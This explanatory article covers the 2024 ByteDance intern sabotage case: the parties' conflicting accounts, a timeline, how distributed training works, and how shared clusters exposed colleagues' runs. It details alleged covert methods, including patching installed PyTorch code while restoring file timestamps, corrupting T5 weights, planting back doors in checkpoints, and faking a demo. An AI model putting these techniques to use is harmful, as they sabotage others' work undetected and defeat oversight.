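# The ByteDance intern who sabotaged model training in 2024

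## What happened, and the basics of a large training run

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern named Keyu Tian for interfering with AI models his teammates were training. Tian admits to some of it. On a podcast in October 2026, he said he had stopped or frozen one fellow intern's programs about five times in roughly ten days, according to *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a comparison of the competing accounts by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. ByteDance alleges deliberate attacks on the team's research over June and July 2024. Former colleagues allege nearly five months of tampering across two projects, most of it made to look like ordinary breakdowns. ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan (US$1.1 million), according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). A Beijing court awarded the company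 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and stripped Tian of his intern pay, according to Bloomberg, which saw the ruling and whose report is relayed in *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) on the news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from the parties themselves. ByteDance issued an internal disciplinary notice on 5 November 2024 (the "company notice" from here on), and *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news account 申妈的朋友圈, gives its main points. Tian gave his version on the podcast. The colleagues posted theirs (the "colleagues' statement") on GitHub, a code-sharing site. *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the statement runs to more than ten thousand Chinese characters and that five former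 teammates vouched for it by name. No known court finding covers the statement's allegations, and the text of the first ruling was still unpublished in mid-October 2026. Many of the dates below therefore rest on someone's word, and the right-hand column identifies the source.

| Date | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Earliest alleged tampering, with the image project LlamaGen | Colleagues' statement |
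| April 2024 | ByteDance starts the video project Goku | Colleagues' statement |
| May–July 2024 | Goku's training fails again and again | Colleagues' statement |
| June 2024 | GPUs begin to shift towards Goku | Colleagues' statement |
| June–July 2024 | Tian attacks the team's training jobs | Company notice |
| About ten days in 2024 | Tian stops or freezes one intern's jobs some five times | Tian, on the podcast |
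| 30 July 2024 | A team member finds altered code on one machine | Colleagues' statement |
| 31 July 2024 | Another finds suspicious scripts in Tian's personal directory | Colleagues' statement |
| Late July 2024 | Tian apologises at a large internal video meeting | Tian, on the podcast |
| August 2024 | ByteDance dismisses Tian | ByteDance |
| 19 October 2024 | ByteDance confirms the incident in public | ByteDance, as dated by 字母榜 |
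| 5 November 2024 | ByteDance sends the company notice to all staff | ByteDance, as dated by 申妈的朋友圈 |
| 25 November 2024 | Beijing's Haidian District People's Court accepts the lawsuit | 申妈的朋友圈 |
| 4 December 2024 | A paper with Tian as first author wins a major award | Press reports |
| Before 8 October 2026 | The Haidian court gives its first ruling | Bloomberg, relayed by 凤凰网 |
| 7 October 2026 | News breaks that Tian's start-up has raised nearly US$30 million | Press reports, as dated by 字母榜 |
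| 12 October 2026 | The podcast with Tian appears | 虎嗅网 |
| Less than 13 hours later | The colleagues' statement appears | 虎嗅网 |
| 16 October 2026 | ByteDance's appeal is still pending | 字母榜 |

The starting date matters because it determines the detection lag, the time between the first act of tampering and people recognising it as deliberate. The lag was four to five months by the colleagues' dates and at most two months by ByteDance's.

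### The team and its three projects

Tian joined ByteDance's commercialization technology team in 2021, while he was an undergraduate at Beihang University in Beijing, and stayed on after moving to Peking University for graduate study in 2022. Some reports describe him as a doctoral student, but according to Phoenix's relay of the Bloomberg story, he was to finish a master's in 2025. By 2024 he had been there longer than any other intern. The team was part of the commercial products department, separate from ByteDance's AI Lab, but it researched models that generate images and video. In October 2024, Wu, a reporter for the technology news site TechNode, reported that ByteDance said the interference had not affected its online operations or any other commercial project.

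Interns carried many of this team's projects, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网). A second Huxiu article, *双面田柯宇* (2026), reports that doctoral students on internships had leading roles on both LlamaGen and Goku. People in such roles start large jobs on the company's computers, read one another's results and borrow one another's files, and this was ordinary work for Tian too.

Tian's own project was VAR, short for visual autoregressive modeling. An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it, much as a chatbot writes a sentence. Earlier image models of this kind flattened a picture into one long row of small patches and predicted them one at a time, which was slow and gave poor pictures. VAR instead predicts a very coarse version of the whole picture, then successively finer ones. According to 虎嗅网, this made generation nearly 20 times faster and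 lowered FID, the usual measure of image quality, from 18.65 to 1.73 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. Nine days after the court accepted the lawsuit, Xu (2024) reported in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award* that the VAR paper had won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2024 Tian was also leading a formally approved follow-up project, a version of VAR that would draw pictures from written descriptions. It used more than a thousand GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic of training.

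LlamaGen was also autoregressive, but it was a much smaller research project, led by an intern and running on fewer than 100 GPUs in the spring of 2024. To generate images from written descriptions, it used T5, a published language model that turns a sentence into numbers an image generator can use.

Goku generated video using the rival approach, diffusion, in which a model starts from random noise and removes it little by little until a picture or clip is left. It was a group effort from the beginning, so an outsider who disturbed one Goku run was likely to make several people lose work.

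### How GPUs moved towards Goku

In February 2024 OpenAI presented Sora, a text-to-video model. ByteDance started Goku two months later, and at first VAR and Goku had roughly equal numbers of GPUs, according to the colleagues' statement. In June Kuaishou, ByteDance's rival in short video, released a video generator called Kling. Three teams inside ByteDance were working on video generation by then, and management decided to concentrate the effort. Goku began to receive more GPUs and got newly rented ones first, and infrastructure engineers from Seed, ByteDance's main AI research division, joined to help keep training stable.

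虎嗅网 cites a market estimate that ByteDance bought about 230,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs in 2024, level with Tencent and behind only Microsoft. But a researcher depends on the team's own allotment, which determines how many experiments can run in a week and how large they can be. In its notice, the company gave discontent over the division of resources as Tian's motive, which Tian denies. The June shift fits the company's dates for the tampering well, but fits the colleagues' dates less well, because in March Goku did not yet exist and LlamaGen was using very little computing power. In their statement, however, the colleagues claim that VAR was already badly short of computing power in March.

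### One step of a training run

A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the model's output comes close to matching the data. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), retelling the colleagues' explanation for lay readers, compares training to walking step by step in the direction that reduces the error.

A training run is one continuous job made up of many thousands of these steps, often on hundreds of GPUs. The GPUs sit in servers, or machines, usually eight to a machine. Each GPU usually has its own running copy of the training program, called a process. In the simplest arrangement, every process holds the same weights and works on different data. Very large models also need their weights divided among several GPUs, but the outline is the same. Two processes, A and B, are enough to show how a step works.

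Processes A and B must first each read a share of the data. The order should be random, since a model trained on all its cat pictures in one block tends to learn badly. A computer's shuffle only looks random, because the program calculates the order from a starting number, the random seed, and the same seed always produces the same order. Suppose the data consist of eight pictures, and both processes shuffle the list with the same seed and get 5, 2, 8, 1, 7, 3, 6, 4. Process A takes every other picture starting with the first, so 5, 8, 7 and 6. Process B takes the rest, 2, 1, 3 and 4. Their shares cover all eight pictures without overlap, and the processes don't have to communicate to divide them.

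This works only if the seeds match. PyTorch, the open-source library that handles most of the routine work in such training programs, forms the seed by adding the number of the current pass through the data to a fixed base, as 字母榜 explains. The order then changes with each pass, but anyone who knows the base can reproduce it. When a run goes wrong, engineers rely on this to feed the model the same pictures in the same order and see whether the fault comes back.

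Next, each process measures how wrong the model is. Suppose the model has a single weight, 2, which it multiplies by an input to make a prediction. Process A has an example with input 1 and correct answer 5. The model predicts 2 and misses by 3. Squaring the miss gives an error, or loss, of 9. Process B has an example with input 2 and correct answer 6, so the model predicts 4, misses by 2, and the loss is 4. The average loss is 6.5.

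Each process then works out its gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if the weight went up slightly. For a squared miss the formula is 2 × (prediction − answer) × input:

- Process A: 2 × (2 − 5) × 1 = −6
- Process B: 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8

Both gradients are negative, so raising the weight would lower the loss. But they differ in size, and if each process updated the weight using only its own gradient, the two would end the step with different models. So the processes exchange gradients in an operation called all-reduce, and both get the average, −7.

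A large run is also most fragile during the exchange. Processes that reach it early wait for the others, so if one has crashed or fails to join, the whole run stalls. Hundreds of GPUs can sit idle because of one until a time limit ends the job.

Many programs add a safety check here, called gradient clipping. They measure the gradient's overall size, or norm, and shrink the gradient if the norm exceeds a set limit, so that a few strange examples cannot change the model too much. A limit of 10 would leave the −7 in the example unchanged, while a limit of 5 would reduce it to −5.

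Last comes the optimizer, the part of the program that changes the weights. In its plainest form it follows one rule:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 2 − 0.05 × (−7) = 2.35. Process A's loss then falls from 9 to about 7.0 and process B's from 4 to about 1.7, so the average falls from 6.5 to about 4.4. The minus sign in the rule is essential because a gradient points towards higher loss and the optimizer has to go the other way. AdamW, an optimizer widely used for large models, also keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step length for each weight separately, but it too moves against the gradient.

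Both processes started from 2 and applied the same −7, so both now hold 2.35 and can begin the next step. Over a long run the loss should fall gradually, with some fluctuation, and engineers watch its curve for trouble. A sudden rise is called a loss spike. Bad data, a learning rate that is too high, a failing chip or a mistake in the code can cause one.

### Where the code and the saved work sit

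Because long runs break down, the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights from which training can resume. A run that saves every 1,000 steps and crashes at step 5,700 goes back to step 5,000 and loses 700 steps of work. If the weights were already damaged at step 5,000, the restored model has the same damage.

Checkpoints, training data and downloaded models such as T5 take up a lot of space, and many machines need the same copies. To save time and money, teams keep them on shared storage, which consists of disks that many users and machines can read and sometimes write to. If one person changes a file there, the change can affect others who use the file and have no reason to check it again.

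The training program usually runs in a container, a packaged software environment with its own copies of the libraries it needs, including PyTorch. A researcher's script mostly describes the model and the experiment, while the library provides the shuffling, the exchange of gradients, the clipping and often the optimizer. Researchers edit their scripts all the time but seldom open the library files. Somebody with administrator rights, meaning permission to change any file or stop any program on a machine or in a container, can edit those files too, and every process that later loads the edited copy will run the altered code. Computing clusters guard against this with isolation, technical limits that keep one user from reading, changing or stopping another's work. The colleagues say that on 30 July 2024 they found altered code in PyTorch's own shuffling routine, inside a container on one machine.

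## What the company, the intern and his colleagues each say

The case first became public through rumours in October 2024, two months after ByteDance dismissed Tian. ByteDance, Tian and his former colleagues have since given their own accounts, which agree on little except that Tian interfered with someone's training.

### Rumours, a correction and a disciplinary notice

People on Chinese social media wrote that an intern had disrupted more than 8,000 GPUs and cost ByteDance tens of millions of US dollars, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages*. Another rumour was that the intern did this by using a flaw in software from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, to plant harmful code in models the team shared.

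On 19 October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of a research project. It called the figures seriously exaggerated but gave none of its own. The company also said its main large-model projects were unaffected, according to DoNews, a Chinese technology news site.

The sum of money changed in English-language coverage. The Chinese wording, which 凤凰网 quotes, means roughly "ten million US dollars or more". The South China Morning Post reported tens of millions. Two days after ByteDance's correction, Fortune published *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (Rogelberg, 2024) under a headline that stated $10 million in damages as fact.

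The figure of 8,000 GPUs also looks too high. According to 虎嗅网, the colleagues explain why the faults were so hard to find by describing one program running on a hundred machines, ninety-nine of which work normally. At the usual eight GPUs per machine, that makes about 800 GPUs. None of the parties is reported to have mentioned a Hugging Face flaw, although the colleagues allege that Tian hid a back door in a checkpoint.

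ByteDance was more specific in its notice of 5 November, the fourth from its discipline and ethics committee that year. It said that Tian had written and altered code to attack the training of the team's research projects. Wang and Jin, writing for the Shanghai news site Shine, and TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) repeat the dates and motive ByteDance gave, but they are relaying its claims, not independently supporting them.

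### The open letter of December 2024

After the VAR paper won its NeurIPS award, an unsigned open letter titled *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award* appeared on a GitHub website. It asked the research community to reconsider the prize and ByteDance to withdraw the paper. The letter accused Tian of sabotaging at least two research projects over five months by altering PyTorch code, stopping processes, corrupting model weights and putting back doors in checkpoints. It also alleged that he attended the meetings where colleagues tried to find the fault, and adjusted his code based on what he heard.

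The colleagues' 2026 statement repeats nearly all of this. The five-month claim therefore predates the podcast and the news about Tian's start-up by almost two years, so his former colleagues can't have invented it in response to either. But the same people may have produced both documents, so the two can't be treated as independent sources.

The letter is weakest where it connects the sabotage to the prize-winning paper. Its writers claim that Tian broke into company systems to get GPUs for VAR, and that he wanted to eliminate competing research and monopolise the team's resources. But the VAR paper was online within weeks of the first alleged tampering in March, according to 虎嗅网, and Goku's problems began only in May. Attacks on Goku can't have produced results that Tian had already published. At most, the alleged tampering with LlamaGen overlapped the last weeks of work on the paper. The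 letter's writers call the paper "technically sound", and NeurIPS said it judges papers only on their scientific merit.

On the podcast, Tian dismissed the claim that he had seized resources to finish the paper as pure rumour. According to 花儿街参考, a Chinese commentary account, he also said that the intern he had targeted had built a website and written to the NeurIPS organisers to make this accusation. He may well have meant this letter. If he is right about who wrote it, the author had first-hand knowledge and an obvious grievance.

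### The podcast and the colleagues' answer

Tian told his story at length on 12 October 2026, on the podcast *elsewhere别处发生*. He said that a new intern joined the team in 2024 and began holding on to GPUs that others were entitled to use. Later, he said, this intern began stopping other people's programs, choosing colleagues who were too quiet to object. The team complained to its leader, but nothing changed. Tian recalled one evening when a colleague sat looking at his phone and had submitted no jobs, because the new intern would shut them down anyway.

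As the longest-serving intern, Tian felt he should do something. He had GPT write a program that could stop or freeze the other intern's jobs, and ran it by hand. The surplus GPUs would go back to everyone else. He called this "simple justice" but also immature and impulsive, and admitted that he had answered violence with violence. He described it to Bloomberg as a "vigilante act".

One of Tian's answers fits poorly with the rest. When the host asked whether his behaviour and the other intern's were alike, Tian said no, because the other intern had administrator rights and so was acting more openly, 字母榜 reports. Someone with those rights may have been allowed to stop jobs, for instance to make room for more urgent ones. Nobody else has publicly confirmed the bullying, and the other intern's side of it is not known.

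The colleagues answered within hours with a statement in Chinese and English that combines their recollections with internal records, pieces of code and press reports. They reject Tian's version because most of the methods they describe would have disguised deliberate damage as a software fault or failing equipment, and someone who only wanted to stop a bully's jobs would have had little need to do that.

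| | ByteDance | Tian, on the podcast | Colleagues' statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June to July 2024 | About ten days, about five acts | March to July 2024 |
| Targets | Research projects of one team | One intern's jobs and nobody else's | LlamaGen, then Goku |
| Method | Writing and altering code | A program written by GPT, run by hand, that stopped or froze jobs | Altered PyTorch code, noise added to a text model, stopped processes, a back door |
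| Motive | Resentment over the division of resources | Stopping a bully; he never lacked GPUs | VAR was badly short of computing power |
| Harm | Wasted resources; no effect on commercial projects | Some damage to one intern's experiments; wasted time | Months of failed Goku runs; engineers in three cities on watch day and night |

Tian treats the claim that his interference lasted two months as a rumour, but it is ByteDance's own finding. On the podcast, he denied that the interference was continuous, then conceded that it did continue in a way, just not day and night.

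ByteDance and the colleagues also disagree about the dates and about how serious the damage was. The company has stressed that the damage stayed within research, while the colleagues say Goku had by then become the centre of the company's video effort. Both can be true of a project that is not yet a product, but anyone who knew only ByteDance's correction would probably underestimate what the colleagues say they lost.

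### How far to trust each account

Tian's admissions are the strongest evidence, because they count against him. He accepts that he used a program written for the purpose to get into a colleague's jobs, that he broke company rules and that he wasted people's time. These admissions set a minimum for what he did, and he has good reason not to admit more while he has an appeal pending and a young company to run.

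In the first ruling, the court found that Tian breached his contract. The text hasn't been published, so outsiders can't tell which acts the judges accepted or whether they considered anything before June. ByteDance's finding also deserves some weight because the company could question Tian and inspect its systems. But it was about to sue him, and the passages of the notice that the press has quoted contain no technical evidence.

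The claims about March, Goku and hidden changes to the code rest mainly on the colleagues' account. Two of the excerpts they have published are especially important. One is a March 2024 record from ByteDance's internal code store, which they say is Tian's, of code that mixes random noise into T5, the text model LlamaGen relied on. The other shows the altered shuffling routine from 30 July. If the excerpts are genuine, someone wrote this code, but outsiders can't inspect the internal systems and have to take the colleagues' word for who wrote it and where it ran. Researchers sometimes add noise to a model for harmless reasons, such as testing how robust it is, so the March record would not prove intent by itself. The accusation also depends on the altered copy of T5 having reached LlamaGen, which the colleagues say it did.

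The witnesses were in a position to know. They include two joint first authors of the Goku paper and the first author of LlamaGen, and they have staked their professional reputations on the statement. Their own work also suffered, and their projects competed with Tian's for GPUs. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked some of their GitHub profiles and found that they had been interns at ByteDance, which confirms their identities but not their account. As of 16 October, the five had made no public comment beyond the statement, according to 字母榜. Tian had not answered it by 14 October, according to DoNews, and no later reply from him is known.

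The 8,000 GPUs, the tens of millions of dollars and the Hugging Face flaw remain rumours.

Press retellings of the colleagues' statement also disagree with one another:

- 凤凰网科技 counted three named witnesses. 虎嗅网, in an article published half an hour later on the same day, counted five, and so did 字母榜. The colleagues may have added names after the first copies circulated.
- 凤凰网科技 gives the duration as four months, 字母榜 as four to five and 虎嗅网 as nearly five. These are different ways of counting from some point in March to 30 July.
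- Most outlets, including 字母榜 and the technology news outlet 快科技, report that Tian altered the weights of T5. The article *双面田柯宇* instead describes altered text features, the numbers T5 had already calculated from written descriptions and that the team had saved on shared storage.

The last difference affects how far the damage could spread. Altered weights would spoil everything that anyone later calculated with that copy of T5, whereas altered features would spoil only the saved numbers. The weights seem more likely, because in every version LlamaGen recovered after its first author downloaded a fresh copy of them. Both accounts could also be true, since 虎嗅网 reports that LlamaGen used features supplied by Tian, and features calculated with damaged weights would be damaged too. *双面田柯宇* contains other engineering detail that the other retellings lack, and it seems wise to rely less on that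 detail.

### Testing the motives

ByteDance's explanation and Tian's both involve a complaint about how resources were divided. Tian says that one intern was taking more than a fair share. The two sides disagree about whether Tian acted for himself or for his colleagues.

Tian's main argument is that he never lacked GPUs. He says his team leader asked around the company for resources on his behalf. His colleagues contradict him, but the argument would prove little even if he were right, because he could still have resented Goku, a neighbouring project that was getting all the new GPUs from June.

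Tian's explanation fits some of the methods better than others. Stopping a job fits his aim because it frees the job's GPUs for others. Freezing a job fits less well because it leaves the GPUs idle but unavailable to others. Secretly making a run train badly does not fit at all, since a damaged run occupies its GPUs for as long as a healthy one. If the colleagues are right about the hidden changes, Tian's explanation can account for only a small part of what he did.

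The choice of LlamaGen is a problem for both explanations. The colleagues themselves write that there was no large-scale competition for computing power at that stage. Even if LlamaGen had closed and Tian's project, VAR, had received all of its GPUs (fewer than 100), VAR's computing power would have grown by less than a tenth. There was also little surplus to win back for other interns.

Scientific rivalry would explain the events in March better. LlamaGen and VAR both tried to show that autoregressive models could compete with diffusion models in generating images. The December letter suggested a similar motive when it accused Tian of trying to eliminate competing research. This motive is still a guess, and it depends on the colleagues being right that he tampered with LlamaGen at all.

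If Tian did attack Goku to win GPUs for VAR, he failed, because Goku received more machines and engineers during the months when its training kept breaking down.

### What Tian said in 2024

Tian said on the podcast that he had never denied his conduct, but reports from 2024 suggest otherwise. In a screenshot that circulated in WeChat groups that October, he appears to say that he had left ByteDance after publishing his paper, and that someone else had then used a loophole to change the code and blamed him. 虎嗅网 also cites ByteDance insiders who said at the time that he had repeatedly denied the accusations and had reported to the police that people were slandering him. The December letter also claims that he publicly accused other employees of framing him.

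When the host raised this in 2026, Tian answered that he had "absolutely not" blamed anyone else, and that this accusation had upset him the most. He said ByteDance had asked him who was writing the posts about the case and he did not know, so, after checking with the company, he went to the police so that they could find out.

He may have admitted his conduct inside the company and denied it outside. He says he explained everything and apologised at a video meeting in late July 2024, and apologised again before the judge. "Never denied" could be true of those two settings, but not of the WeChat message if the screenshot is genuine, which nobody has publicly established.

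Tian's date for the meeting is hard to reconcile with his colleagues' account. They say that on 30 July he was still telling his team leader he had only wanted to study the code, and that they found his scripts the next day. A full confession in late July would then have to have been on 31 July. Tian may have the date wrong after two years, or the colleagues may have left out part of what happened that week.

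### The allegation about the demo

The colleagues' statement also contains an accusation unrelated to other people's training runs. While Tian was leading the follow-up to VAR, he put a demo of it on the team's internal Discord, a chat service, so that colleagues could try the model every day. The colleagues claim that the demo did not run VAR at all and that its pictures came from PixArt, an image generator that anyone can download.

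They describe how he could have kept this hidden. The system put the word "City" in front of whatever a user typed, so its picture would have differed from PixArt's if a suspicious colleague had given PixArt the same description. Testers wondered why the outlines of city buildings kept appearing in the background. Tian also handed over the demo as a compiled program, they say, so the engineers who installed it couldn't read its code.

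They say the team discovered the substitution in August 2024, while reviewing his work after the internal investigation. The real model was training badly and fell far short of the demo. The team had to redo much of the work, which eventually led to a successor called Infinity.

If true, the substitution would help explain how one person could maintain a set of attack scripts, run a large project and still report steady progress every week, which had puzzled some of the team. But 虎嗅网 notes that only the colleagues have described the substitution and that they have published no technical evidence for it. The accusation does not appear in the December 2024 letter, although by the colleagues' own dates the team had known for months by then. Tian's podcast came out before the statement, and he did not discuss the demo in it.

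According to 字母榜, the colleagues also conclude that the prize-winning paper contains serious fabrication. But a fake demo would show only that Tian deceived his team about the follow-up project, and the paper's results would need a separate check. The paper reports results for an earlier version of VAR on labelled photographs, and its code is public. After Tian had left, ByteDance's researchers built Infinity on VAR, and it was selected for a talk at a major computer-vision conference.

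If anyone kept the demo's descriptions and pictures, they should be able to test the substitution fairly easily by entering the same descriptions into PixArt, with "City" in front, and comparing the results. If the substitution happened, the same random seeds and settings should produce almost identical pictures. Nobody is known to have published such a comparison.

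## How an intern could reach other people's training runs

Tian admits stopping a colleague's jobs, which he could do only if the team's computers let him reach them. ByteDance has not publicly explained how he got access to other people's work. His former colleagues have, and their account has changed little since the first posts about the case. *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, translates an October 2024 GitHub post by people who said they had worked with Tian. They made nearly the same accusations as the December letter, but could then trace the attacks back only about two months.

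The accusations involve files on shared storage, logins to other people's machines, administrator rights, and saved files that can run commands. Researchers had ordinary uses for nearly all of these.

### Files on shared storage

The colleagues say that group members could read and write files in one another's folders on the shared storage, according to 虎嗅网. This access saved them from storing and computing the same data repeatedly, and a single dataset could be several terabytes.

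The text features that LlamaGen needed are a good example. A large T5 model turns each word, or piece of a word, into 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, a caption of 100 pieces takes up about 0.8 megabytes. *Goku* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which also used a T5 model, reports about 160 million captioned images and 36 million captioned video clips in its training data. At that size, features for all the captions would fill about 160 terabytes. Ten researchers with private copies would need 1.6 petabytes, and each would have to run the text model over the whole collection. It takes much less storage and computation for one person to calculate the features and everyone else to read them.

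Write access also let a user change what a colleague's run would read next, and the colleagues' allegation about T5 could be an example. The December letter, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, also says that Tian altered weights his colleagues had already trained, so that nobody could reproduce their results.

But the LlamaGen case may not have depended on write access to other people's files. If Tian supplied the project's text features himself, as 虎嗅网 reports, he only had to change his own files, and stricter folder permissions would not have stopped him. Goku also relied on T5, but in press accounts the colleagues do not claim that a damaged copy reached it.

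The open folders probably helped the team in the end, because on 31 July a teammate was able to look through Tian's own directory.

### Logins to other people's machines

A training run on a hundred machines can fail on any one of them. To find out why, an engineer has to log in to that machine, read the logs and see which process has stopped. As 虎嗅网 points out, someone in charge of a project with more than a thousand GPUs has to be able to log in to the training machines and change their software.

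On Linux, which nearly all such machines run, ordinary users can usually see what other people are running but can stop only their own programs. Tian must therefore have had more than an ordinary login to stop the other intern's job. He may have had administrator rights on the machine, shared an account with the other intern, or had permission in the job-scheduling software to cancel a teammate's jobs. He said on the podcast that he "entered" the other intern's program, but he did not explain what permission he used in the passages that 字母榜 relays.

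Tian's remark about the other intern's administrator rights sounds as though he had none himself. But the colleagues say his scripts used sudo, a Linux command that runs other commands with administrator rights. Both could be true, because by "administrator" Tian may have meant someone who managed the team's job queue. A researcher can easily have full rights on one machine, or inside one container, without any control over the queue.

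It is less clear whether Tian was allowed to log in to the machines that Goku used. According to *双面田柯宇*, he exceeded his authority. But when the login records pointed to him on 30 July, the team leader asked what he had been doing there, and the team did not pursue the matter further that day. This suggests that the team allowed such logins, or at least tolerated them, since a login that the rules plainly barred would have been an offence whatever his reason.

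### Administrator rights and the installed PyTorch

Researchers who train large models need administrator rights more often than most programmers do. They install extra packages, patch PyTorch, and compile custom operators, which are small programs that make a GPU do a particular calculation faster than the standard library would. 虎嗅网 describes all this as part of the daily work of debugging training on many machines.

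The same rights let a user replace a library that other people's jobs load. 字母榜 reports that, according to the colleagues, Tian had scripts that replaced installed PyTorch files with altered ones and then restored each file's modification time, owner and permissions. A file listing would then have shown the usual dates and owners.

It is uncertain how many machines the changes reached. According to 虎嗅网, the colleagues describe changes to a PyTorch environment shared by the entire cluster. But the team found its altered copy on one machine, and the colleagues' example of one faulty machine in a hundred also suggests changes to individual machines, though a change on every machine would look much the same if it rarely took effect.

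### Why version control missed the changes

Software teams usually track their code with Git, a version control program that stores a history of the changes people submit, with names and dates. Git covers only the files in a project's own folder, called its repository, which in a training project are mostly the researchers' scripts and settings. PyTorch is elsewhere in the container, and the project refers to it only by name and perhaps version number.

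A container starts from an image, a fixed template that holds the libraries and other system files. Whatever a user changes while the container is running normally goes into a temporary layer on top. The image stays as it was, and so does the repository. The writers of the December letter made this point when they said that Tian worked inside Docker containers, which Git did not track. (Docker is the best-known container program.)

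Suppose machines A and B start from the same image and the same version of the team's code, and someone then edits one line of PyTorch on B. A run on B now behaves differently from a run on A, but an engineer who compares the team's code on the two machines finds no difference. The PyTorch version numbers also match, because the edit did not change them.

Deleting the container and starting a new one from the image erases the temporary layer, including the tampering and the evidence of it. Anyone who wanted a lasting effect would have had to restore the altered files repeatedly, which may be why the colleagues describe installation scripts and a way of triggering attacks automatically.

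Git recorded the code that the colleagues say mixed noise into T5, because it was in ByteDance's internal code repository. But Git did not hold the damaged model file that the code produced. Teams usually keep such files on shared storage, which records when a file last changed but seldom who changed it or why.

### Saved files that can start commands

Researchers load one another's checkpoints all the time, to resume a run or to build on a colleague's model. In 2024 this involved a risk that many of them ignored. PyTorch's usual checkpoint format can contain instructions as well as numbers, because Python may need to run some code to rebuild a complicated object. Opening a stranger's checkpoint was therefore about as safe as running a stranger's program. (PyTorch's developers changed the default in January 2025, so that loading a file no longer runs arbitrary instructions unless the user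 allows it.)

Commands hidden in a checkpoint could run on every machine that loaded it, with the permissions of whoever started the job. According to 字母榜, the colleagues say Tian used a checkpoint to create a login back door and to trigger later attacks automatically. Much the same account appears in the October post and the December letter.

虎嗅网 instead describes a back door on the shared disk that ran text in a particular folder as commands. *双面田柯宇* adds that new jobs activated it. None of these retellings gives the folder a legitimate purpose. Teams do keep start-up files on shared disks so that a hundred machines begin a run with the same settings, but that doesn't require a folder that runs any text as commands. The checkpoint and the folder may have been two back doors or two parts of one.

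There is less evidence for this than for the altered PyTorch. The press has reproduced code for the T5 noise and for the changed shuffling, but neither excerpt shows a back door. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) cites a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern had used a Hugging Face flaw to put destructive code into a shared model. Models on Hugging Face often came in the same checkpoint format, so this early rumour may be a garbled version of what the colleagues were saying about checkpoints.

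Checkpoints also help engineers investigate faults by letting them return to a saved state and repeat what followed. The Goku paper by Ge and colleagues, which appeared six months after Tian's dismissal, mentions malicious attacks as one reason for wanting this ability.

### Why research groups allow so much access

This much access would be unusual for an intern at most companies, but 虎嗅网 argues that interns on this team differed from regular employees mainly in their contracts. A research group wants people who can produce good papers, and many of those people are still doctoral students. A student who leads a project gets whatever access the project requires. Goku lists the University of Hong Kong, not ByteDance, as the affiliation of both its joint first authors. A rule that gave interns fewer rights would have restricted those two as much as Tian.

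Speed was another reason not to require a second person's approval for every change. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's production platform for language models handles failures. Over three months, engineers deliberately stopped jobs 9,582 times to change their code or data, more than a hundred times a day. One job on 1,000 GPUs started 28 times in ten days, partly because engineers kept adjusting it. If each adjustment had needed approval, many GPUs would have sat idle in the meantime. A research team probably changes its code even more often, and this one was trying to catch up with Sora and Kling.

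Wan and colleagues also treat human error as inevitable, and their platform can return a job to an earlier version of its code. This helps when an engineer submits a faulty change, but it would not undo an unsubmitted edit to an installed library.

The colleagues say it never occurred to them that someone helping to look for the faults might be causing them. According to 虎嗅网, ByteDance's security staff were watching for outside intruders and data leaks, and nobody was checking whether colleagues were sabotaging one another's experiments. ByteDance has not confirmed this.

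### How shared clusters keep users apart

Most large clusters use Slurm or Kubernetes to decide which machines run which job. Kubernetes runs containers in units called pods and groups the pods into namespaces, which companies often assign to whole teams. The table compares how the two programs usually work before a company adds its own rules.

| | Slurm | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Who the job belongs to | The user who submitted it | A namespace |
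| Who can stop it | That user, the coordinators of the user's group, and administrators | Anyone with editing rights in the namespace |
| Who can open a session where it runs | Anyone whose account works on that machine, unless the operators restrict logins to people with a job there | Anyone with editing rights in the namespace |
| Rights inside the job | The user's ordinary rights | Often administrator rights within the container |
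| Access to shared disks | Depends on the permissions of each file | Depends on which disks the container attaches and which user number it runs under |

Slurm separates individual users, while Kubernetes mainly separates groups. If a company gives a team one namespace on Kubernetes and gives everyone on the team the standard editing rights, any member can enter or stop another member's job, but people outside the team can't. A Slurm user normally can't stop a teammate's job, but a coordinator can, and that role would fit Tian's description of an intern who openly stopped other people's programs.

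Shared disks weaken the separation in both systems. Many file servers identify a user by the user number that the machine sends. Somebody with administrator rights on that machine can use a colleague's number, and the server cannot distinguish the two people. Administrator rights inside one container are less dangerous, because the container has its own copies of the libraries. But if the container attaches the team's shared disk, those rights may extend to files that other people's jobs will read. If all members of a group can write in one another's folders, any of them can change such files there without special rights.

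No press account names the scheduler that Tian's team used in 2024. Wan et al. refer to pods on the production platform, which suggests that it ran on Kubernetes, but a research team in another department may have worked differently. Tian's colleagues mention a machine's "owner" and a record of who logged in to it, which suggests that researchers kept particular machines for long periods and logged in to them directly. A scheduler offers little protection in that arrangement, because people can bypass it by logging in directly.

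### Was the problem between teams or inside one?

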